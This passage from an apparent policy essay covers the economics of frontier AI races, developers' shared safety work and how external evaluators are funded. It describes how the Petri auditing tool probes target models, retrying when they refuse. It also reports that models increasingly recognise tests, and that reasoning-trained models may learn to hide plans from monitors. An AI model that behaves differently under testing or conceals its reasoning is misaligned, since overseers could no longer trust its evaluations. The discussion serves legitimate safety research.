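*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, models a similar race numerically. Three developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize. Each year a developer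 is ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each advance, but each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083.

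Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a lead helps in winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If one rule set the same research share for all three developers, a reduction of only 0.0025 would justify the delay, because one of them wins the prize whatever the pace. In the baseline, racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they would put only 0.06% into research, finish in 69 months and face a risk of about 6%.

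The safety share in the baseline is 5%. Gan then raises it for every developer at once:

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under the best common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a 25% safety share, the developers move all the computing power that had served customers to research. The model's formulas imply that the risk would have been about 46% if the developers had kept research at 50%. Speeding up therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

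Gan gets a similar result by making each month of safety research more productive, which is closer to what happens when A publishes a method that everyone uses. If productivity rises by a quarter, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the developers kept their old speed. Instead, they raise their research share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, speeding up cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. If that held outside the model, each $1 million that A spent on shared methods would reduce risk about as much as $660,000 to $740,000 would if no one sped up. A's extra work would then do less good, but on the slack-taking view A would still have to do it. A can also choose not to speed up, whereas all three developers do in Gan's calculation.

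One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same share would bring. Gan calculates the effect of one developer holding back, but not of one developer alone raising its safety share. The result still suggests that a careful developer should not expect its example to end the race. A pledge that covers only safety spending would not end it either, a point Gan applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls but not speed.

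If every developer published all its capability findings at once, however, nobody could get ahead and the contest for the prize would disappear. Every developer's research would also advance a shared frontier, so each would weigh the whole danger its work added. In the model, they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would fall short, because companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who could use the findings. The result also requires every developer to publish, because if only A did, its rivals could use its findings and keep their own secret.

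Gan's figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses the same example's 40% risk under strict safety regulation to set how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes the 50% research share and chooses the strength of the contest to produce it. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and the best common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the assumed research share an equilibrium.

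The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, and it keeps each developer's research share constant, so none can react to a rival's lead. Developers don't choose their safety spending either. If they did, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers adds nothing to their payoff. The model therefore shows how developers might speed up when safety improves, but not whether one would cut its own safety work because A had done more.

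### Which safety goods raise the pace

Together the models suggest different effects for different safety goods:

| Safety good | What it changes | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing research that keeps producing new methods | Speed of safety progress | Makes pacing easier |
| One published method or test | A one-off rise in the safety threshold | A sprint to the new threshold if firms are pacing |
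| Better containment of dangerous models | Hazard at a given gap | Makes racing easier |
| A free method that makes rivals' safety research more productive | What a month of safety work achieves | Faster race, but lower risk overall |
| A rule that requires more safety spending | Every developer's safety share | Faster race, but lower risk overall |
| A method that also improves products | Performance for the same computing power | Faster race even among developers that ignore risk |

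One piece of work can belong in several rows. RLHF, for example, improved products and may also have made models safer and given safety researchers a technique to build on. The table shows what A should look for, but not how large each effect is.

To measure the effects, a researcher would need to know how each rival divides its computing power before and after it adopts A's method. Suppose B starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If the method crowds out B's safety work, the safety share might fall to 3%. If B speeds up because it feels safer, research might rise to 58% while safety stays at 5%. If the method mainly improves products, the shares might not change, but B's models would improve faster on the same computing power. The researcher would also need to compare B with developers that had not adopted the method, since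 a new investor or a rival's launch could also raise B's research share.

A needs no data from its rivals to test whether a method improves a product. It could train two copies of a model with the same computing power, one with the method and one without, and compare what they can do. Scores on standard tests would not be enough. In the debate over RLHF, Christiano cited comparisons in which it made only a modest difference. Another commenter answered that ordinary tests reveal little about how a chatbot will hold up against people trying to make it misbehave, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to sell it. The evidence offered was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT in public and which, according to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained without RLHF.

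Testing whether safety work advances capabilities could be very valuable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a regulator that must fix how one developer divides its computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capabilities, a well-chosen fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest risk an informed regulator could reach with a rule of the same kind. Where safety work does advance capabilities, the rule can leave the risk 5.9 points too high. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capabilities removes this excess risk, but learning whether safety research is weak does not change it.

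That regulator would welcome a boost to capabilities, because it controls the developer's speed and can use the time saved for more safety work. A has no such control over B and C. If A's test shows that a method improves products far more than safety, A should spend the extra 30 units on work that rivals cannot so easily use to speed up.

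## What frontier developers publish, share and fund

Real developers are harder to compare than A, B and C, but their records show that a few companies produce most of the safety work outsiders can use and several produce almost none.

### Published research

The fullest count of technical safety papers is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on nine developers from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025. The institute extended it to May 2026 and added five developers. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, either from people misusing a model or from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It leaves out papers on hallucinations (facts a model invents) and the reports that accompany new models.

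| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three companies wrote 114 of the 127 papers. Google DeepMind's yearly output fell from 13 papers to 9 while Anthropic's rose from 7 to 20, which is the pattern crowding out would produce. But Google DeepMind then published 7 papers in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 17 a year, even though Anthropic had not slowed. With numbers this small, one team splitting a project into two papers can change the trend.

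The count gives a paper about one small experiment the same weight as one that took several years. It may also miss research in Chinese, and it leaves out useful disclosures that are not research papers. For example, OpenAI started a blog in December 2025 to share unfinished safety research.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it used that blog in May 2026 to describe a mistake of its own. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read that reasoning for signs that the model plans something harmful. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model may learn to hide its plans. OpenAI found that it had accidentally trained some of its released models this way, to a limited extent. It corrected the training and saw no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. A rival that trains models in a similar way can now check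 for the same mistake with little effort.

### Safeguards and interpretability tools

Developers can also release safety tools for others to use in their own products. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels users' requests and chatbots' answers as safe or unsafe. The licence let thousands of small firms place it between their chatbots and the public. The few rivals as large as Google needed Meta's permission, because the licence required it of any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released its Llama 2 model.

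OpenAI released a more flexible filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model classifies the text under that policy and gives its reasoning. A company can therefore change its rules without training a new filter. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially.

Google DeepMind's main release in this field is Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders published in July 2024 under a licence that requires only attribution. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that help people study a model by breaking its internal activity into separate features, such as one that becomes active when the text is about a particular subject. University researchers could seldom afford to train so many. Each autoencoder works only on the Gemma model it was built for, so a rival can learn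 from the method but cannot use the collection to inspect its own models.

None of these releases would do much to make up for the safety work developer C neglects. A frontier developer can build its own filter if it wants one, so a free one mostly saves it money. Smaller companies, which could not build one, gain more.

### How Petri works and who uses it

Petri is a better test of whether one developer's tool can serve its rivals, because it works on any language model. Anthropic released it in October 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and change the code. Petri uses other models to talk to a model and look for bad behaviour, which might once have taken a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme weeks.

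According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a test, or audit, starts from a "seed instruction", which describes a situation in ordinary language. The documentation's running example tells a model to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode, does not realise it, and wants support for destructive plans. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The auditor, a model that runs the test, sets the scene. It writes the background instructions for the model under test (the target) and invents any software tools that the scene needs.
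2. The auditor plays the user and talks to the target over several turns.
3. If the target refuses to go along, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them on a set of dimensions, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The researcher receives the scores and the transcripts, so they can check whether the judge scored fairly. The software is free, but the user pays to run all three models. A sample command from Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* uses Claude models for all three roles. A user has good reason to choose other models, because a judge from the same family as the target may share its blind spots.

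Petri has needed regular updates. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now tell tests from real use more often. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced measures to make tests harder to recognise, along with 70 new scenarios. A third version followed in May, with an add-on named Dish. In an ordinary audit, the target sees invented tools. According to its PyPI page, Dish instead places the target inside a real coding product, with that product's own instructions and tools. It supports Anthropic's Claude Code and two rival products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

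Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, another of its open tools. Petri looks for many kinds of trouble, while Bloom examines one behaviour in depth. The user describes the behaviour, such as political bias, and Bloom writes the scenarios, runs the conversations and scores the results. Because the tests vary with the user's description, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* recommends publishing that description with any score. Varying the tests makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also makes two companies' scores harder to compare.

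Anthropic names one outside user of Petri, the British government's AI Security Institute, which made the tool a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic wrote when it released Petri that the institute had also used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute was therefore checking Anthropic's model partly with Anthropic's software, and its tests could have missed whatever the software missed.

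Anthropic's announcements name no rival developer as a user of Petri. Dish shows that outsiders can test a rival's product with Petri, which is useful to the public even if the rival never runs it. But Petri makes up for safety work a rival neglects only if someone acts on the faults it finds, and only the rival can retrain its model.

A competitor might hesitate to judge its models with a tool that Anthropic controls. Anthropic has tried to address this by handing Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the handover on 8 May. Anthropic said that independence from any developer would help others see the results as neutral and credible. It had earlier given its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. Companies often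 do this with software they want competitors to adopt, though they give up some control.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The cross-testing that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025 is the best evidence that a developer's testing methods can be useful to a direct rival. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic used automated auditing agents of the kind it later released as Petri.

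Each company found faults in the other's models and strengths that its own lacked. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes. A company that tested only its own models might have regarded its balance between refusing and guessing as normal.

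Because the two companies published the results, outsiders benefited too. But the models tested were already on sale, so customers had been using any faulty ones for weeks or months. It was also a single exercise between two of the companies that already publish the most, so it provided no information about developers such as xAI.

### Grants, credits and fellowships

Developers also pay outsiders to do safety research, though the amounts are small for companies of their size.

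| Donor | Programme | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum members and charities | AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | October 2023 |
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | December 2023 |
| OpenAI | The UK's Alignment Project | $7.5 million | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Research on AI and mental health | $2 million | Projects under way in 2026 |
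| Google DeepMind | AI Safety Research Fund | $5–15 million a year, according to an outside website | Continuing |
| Anthropic | Credits for outside researchers | Usually $1,000 each | Continuing |

The announced totals for the first two programmes included money from wealthy donors, so the companies' own contributions were smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund with several charities and philanthropists. OpenAI named the "superalignment" grants after its team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved that team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants.

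The Future of Life Institute lists the other four. Its figure for Google DeepMind comes from a grants website, not from Google, so it is less reliable than the rest. The institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025. Its gift to the Alignment Project is less than 0.04% of that. If the figure for Google DeepMind is right, even $15 million a year would be less than 0.005% of the 2024 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was $350 billion. These comparisons leave out what the companies spend on their own safety staff, which is probably far more. But they make it hard to argue that grants are close to the limit of what a large developer can afford.

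The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised much more. In March 2026 it committed at least $1 billion over the next 12 months, the first part of a planned $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". The resilience work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, and a co-founder of OpenAI leads it. In the institute's survey, OpenAI gave no figure for safety research alone. The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion after the company restructured in 2025. If the foundation spends heavily on safety research, its funding could exceed every grant in the table, but it depends on the commercial success of the company whose risks it is trying to reduce.

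Developers also give researchers credits to spend on their models. Anthropic usually grants $1,000, and OpenAI offers up to $1,000 on similar terms. These credits cost the companies less than their face value, because serving a model costs less than they charge for it. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project equals 7,500 grants of $1,000.

Anthropic's fellowship programme pays researchers for four months and pairs them with its staff. Petri, which people outside the company use, came out of this programme. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also teach at MATS, an independent programme that trains new safety researchers.

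### Whether grants steer research

A donor can influence a field by choosing what to fund. Anthropic offers credits for the safety topics it considers a high priority, and because these work only on its own models, they push researchers towards studying those models. Mentors from the three leading developers offer nearly the same subjects: ways to control untrusted models, ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, the inner workings of models, security and a few others. The topics the website lists for Google DeepMind's fund are similar.

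Some of the experts who grade the companies doubt that these subjects deserve so much of the field's attention. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Another pointed out that chatbots had already contributed to suicides by agreeing with users too readily, and that making models more obedient does not solve that problem. Developers' funding could make such doubts rarer, because a young researcher is more likely to get a fellowship in interpretability than in a field that treats it as a distraction.

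Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Developers may fund these subjects because they are promising, and a company's staff may know better than outsiders which problems the next model will raise. OpenAI's mental-health grants show that a donor can pay for research into the harm its own product does. More than 1,000 people applied for that $2 million, which is less than $2,000 per applicant, so far more researchers want to do this work than the programme can support.

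A donor has less influence if somebody else picks the recipients. The UK's AI Security Institute created and runs the Alignment Project, so OpenAI is funding a programme whose priorities it does not set alone. Developer A could put its extra units into a similar programme. This would also answer Finley's point that companies may choose which safety work to pay for, because neither A nor its rivals would have to accept each other's preferred projects.

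### Companies that release little

xAI publishes a report with each major model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and tests whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. xAI has also released some system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. But one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. The institute also found no safety papers, no mentoring programme and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

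The institute found no outside safety research funded by DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, but these developers release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. With the weights, researchers can study a model's internals, train it further and see which safeguards survive. DeepSeek also publishes versions saved during training, so researchers can find when a behaviour first appeared. Alibaba releases its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence or a more restrictive research licence.

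Anthropic reserves deep access to Claude for "a very limited number" of testing partners, so outsiders can study Qwen, whose weights are public, more thoroughly. Releasing weights makes other people's safety work possible, but it is not safety work in itself, and it also allows anyone to remove the safeguards. These companies have commercial reasons to do it, such as attracting developers who will build on their models. Whether a release should count toward a company's fair share of safety work depends on how dangerous the model is. For a weak model, the help to researchers probably outweighs the risk. For a model that could help an amateur build a weapon, the release could add more danger than the resulting research removes.

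### What developers hold back

Some safety findings would be dangerous to publish in full. A developer that published a reliable way around its safeguards could teach it to criminals, and a full account of how a model found an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software would help anyone trying to break in. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem with gpt-oss, a model with open weights. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained versions of the model on biological and cyber tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It published the findings but did not release the altered versions. Partial publication like this often gives rivals the method and the conclusion, which are most of what they need.

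Commercial secrecy is harder to defend, and companies seldom admit to it. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field is changing quickly and many questions remain open. Those are reasons to publish a draft and revise it, as other developers do with their safety frameworks. Secrecy is easier to justify when the safety work would also help a competitor build a better product, as with RLHF.

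Competition law gives companies another reason not to share information with each other. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead discusses four ways cooperation between developers could worry American regulators. Companies that agree to delay a model are limiting output. They could be fixing prices if they agreed to add the same charge for safety testing, and dividing the market if they promised to stay out of each other's lines of business. Sharing test results may also reveal sensitive facts about unreleased products.

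The antitrust rules became less clear in 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines from 2000, which accepted that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Felstead, like the Lawfare article, calls for clearer limits. He suggests modelling new laws on those that already protect joint research and some exchanges of information. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation.

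However, antitrust law mainly concerns agreements between companies. A developer does not need a rival's consent to publish a paper, release a tool or give money to a university. The law can help explain why developers do not plan research together, but not why four of the nine have published no safety papers. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models without the reforms Felstead proposes.

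In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Private sharing is a sensible way to handle findings that would help attackers, because a company can warn its rivals without informing attackers. But Felstead notes that the forum has released very few details of how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot tell how often members use it, which members contribute, or whether a warning has ever led one to fix a model. Only members receive the information, so it does not reach xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral unless a member tells them separately.

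### Duty, marketing or recruitment

A developer can have several reasons for releasing the same piece of safety work. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported that Anthropic tested 14 leading models when it launched the tool. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional, and anyone could rerun the tests. Still, the launch gave the public a useful tool and Anthropic a favourable comparison with its main rival.

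One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers uses the term "safety-washing" for companies that advertise their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ very little on the largest risks. Fellowships and published papers also have a commercial use, because they help companies recruit. During a four-month fellowship, a company can see how a researcher thinks before offering them a job, and published papers attract scientists who want their work to be public.

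People at risk have little reason to care why a developer protects them. A free filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging a suicide does so whether Meta released it out of duty or to promote its models. Motive matters more when it affects what the developer will do next. A company that publishes for its reputation has a reason to hold back unflattering results and to stop when customers lose interest. OpenAI's account of its training mistake is more reassuring than a favourable comparison because it brought little obvious commercial benefit. Even that evidence is imperfect, since OpenAI cited the account in a survey that helps determine its grade.

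A commercial benefit also reduces a developer's sacrifice. Suppose A spends $5 million on fellowships and saves $2 million that it would otherwise have paid recruiters. It has supplied $5 million of safety work at a net cost of $3 million. If the slack-taking view limits A's sacrifice, only the $3 million should count towards that limit, so A can afford to do $2 million more. A also has a weaker claim to compensation from B and C, because it has already recovered part of the cost.

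### Who leaves slack

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade frontier AI developers on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The experts considered 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, and each gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall grade. The last column gives the grade for the domain that includes published safety research and support for outside researchers.

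| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

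The changes in scores over time are less certain than they look. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.65 in the 2026 edition. xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it either. A company that does not answer the survey may get a low grade because it does little safety work or because it discloses little.

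The institute acknowledges most of these problems. It relies on what companies choose to publish and cannot verify their claims. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. One reviewer warned that the marks for current harms do not fully represent those harms. The institute also has views about how companies should behave. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, which a company trying to build superintelligence could hardly do.

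The bigger difficulty for the question of slack is that the index mostly measures how a company manages its own products. Published research and support for outsiders are two of the four indicators under existential safety, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If experts weighted those four indicators equally, the two would make up only a twelfth of the overall grade. Letter grades also hide differences at the bottom of the scale. Meta and Mistral both have an F for existential safety, although Meta wrote nine safety papers and released Llama Guard, while Mistral wrote no safety papers.

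xAI does poorly on the paper counts, the list of grants and the index. It trains frontier models, but the institute could find no safety papers, grants or fellowships from it, so it falls short under any measure that gives it a meaningful share of the work. Z.ai and Mistral also have no papers, but they are small, and if shares follow revenue, theirs are much smaller. Whether DeepSeek falls short depends on how much credit its open weights deserve.

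Whether Meta does its share of safety work depends on which revenue one counts. Nine papers in three and a half years and no dedicated grant programme look like a large shortfall for a company that took in more than $160 billion in 2024, but Meta's share would be far smaller if only its income from AI models counted. Counting Alphabet's whole revenue could also leave Google DeepMind short despite its 40 papers, because Alphabet is larger still.

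Anthropic has the best record on papers and the highest grade, but it may still not have done its fair share. A reviewer wrote that its retreat from a promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". No one has estimated how much safety work the industry needs, so the evidence is enough to identify a developer that has done almost nothing, but not to confirm that any developer has done enough.

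## Whether developers should pay the evaluators who examine them

Outsiders need to see a company's models and records to check the claims that the Future of Life Institute had to take on trust, and this checking takes weeks of skilled work and a lot of computing power. The developer seems the natural one to pay, since it creates the risk and has the money, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an evaluator must ask itself "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

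### How a developer can influence its evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators, using different methods, would estimate the chance that a model helps someone commit a serious crime at 2%, 5% and 11%. The developer can pick the one whose methods give 2%, and that evaluator will sincerely report it. Experts doubt evaluators' independence partly because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

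The hope of another contract is a more familiar problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year after costs from a contract that the developer has a 90% chance of renewing each year. The evaluator can expect nine more years of income, or $9 million. If an unfavourable report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the expected income falls to $6 million, so an honest unfavourable report would cost the evaluator $3 million. A reputation for honesty might win the evaluator other clients, but only a few companies train frontier models.

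A developer can apply the same pressure without paying an evaluator, because it decides what the evaluator sees and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Several evaluators have adopted a standard called AEF-1, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

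Developers may also want a say over what evaluators publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this in talks with outside reviewers because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since details of how a company trained a model can be valuable to competitors. But the same details can be the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous, so redacting them may remove the support for a warning.

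Evaluators' staff may have personal conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about assessors who later take jobs at companies they examined, and about assessors who came from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

Their historical example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. On their account, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. The consulting fees greatly increased what Andersen stood to lose by reporting honestly. If the evaluator in the example above also earned $4 million a year from consulting for the same developer, and stood to lose both contracts, the unfavourable report would cost it $15 million instead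 of $3 million.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the payer changes comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required factories that were likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They placed about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

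1. The factory no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned auditors at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they examined then cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding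 more honest auditors.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much the central pool would have achieved alone. An auditor whose fee no longer depends on the factory may still invent a plausible number to save time, but the repeat measurements made that risky.

Repeat measurements would be much harder for AI. A technician can hold a probe in the same chimney the following week, but two competent teams could judge differently whether a developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Random assignment would also mean less because the field has a few dozen organisations and fewer still can test frontier models. Most importantly, Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit, and they had reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them. A developer that disliked the evaluator it drew could refuse to let it in. So the experiment supports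 having someone other than the examined companies choose and pay evaluators, but it does not show that this would work for companies that can opt out.

### How evaluators pay their way now

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the best-known external evaluator. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. METR relies on donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It announced about $17 million from one group of donors in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, but in August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC.

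METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from frontier developers' employees or donations made at their direction. Barnes, METR's founder, described a looser rule in an earlier appeal for funds. METR was then open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR does accept free use of developers' models, which it calls significant. It has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR could reduce this dependence by using some of its $71 million to pay for publicly available models. Unreleased models are not for sale, so it would still need the developers' permission to test them.

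Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users or developers, takes the opposite approach. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. These rules would have stopped much of what went wrong at Arthur Andersen, but they do not solve the $3 million problem, because a client that dislikes a report can still decline to order another.

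Other evaluators rely on investors or on a larger parent company. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Faculty, which is testing Anthropic's safeguards, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture could survive losing any single client, so it is less vulnerable than a small evaluator. But it also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR reported that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this potential conflict.

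### The case against METR and its reply

Critics of METR point to its staff and donors. El Destape, an Argentine news site, reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR has disclosed some of these links itself. It works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some of the people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company staff.

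METR replies that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Under its policy, it weighs the skills an assessment needs against the risk of bias, so someone with ties to a company may still take part. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they examine. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave no one able to do the work.

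METR's record suggests that these ties have not made it submissive. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and wrote that it did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had shared private material for that review, and five months later it gave METR far more access. In this case, at least, an unfavourable review did not prevent the evaluator's next engagement. But Anthropic had by then publicly promised to welcome scrutiny, and dropping its best-known critic would have looked bad.

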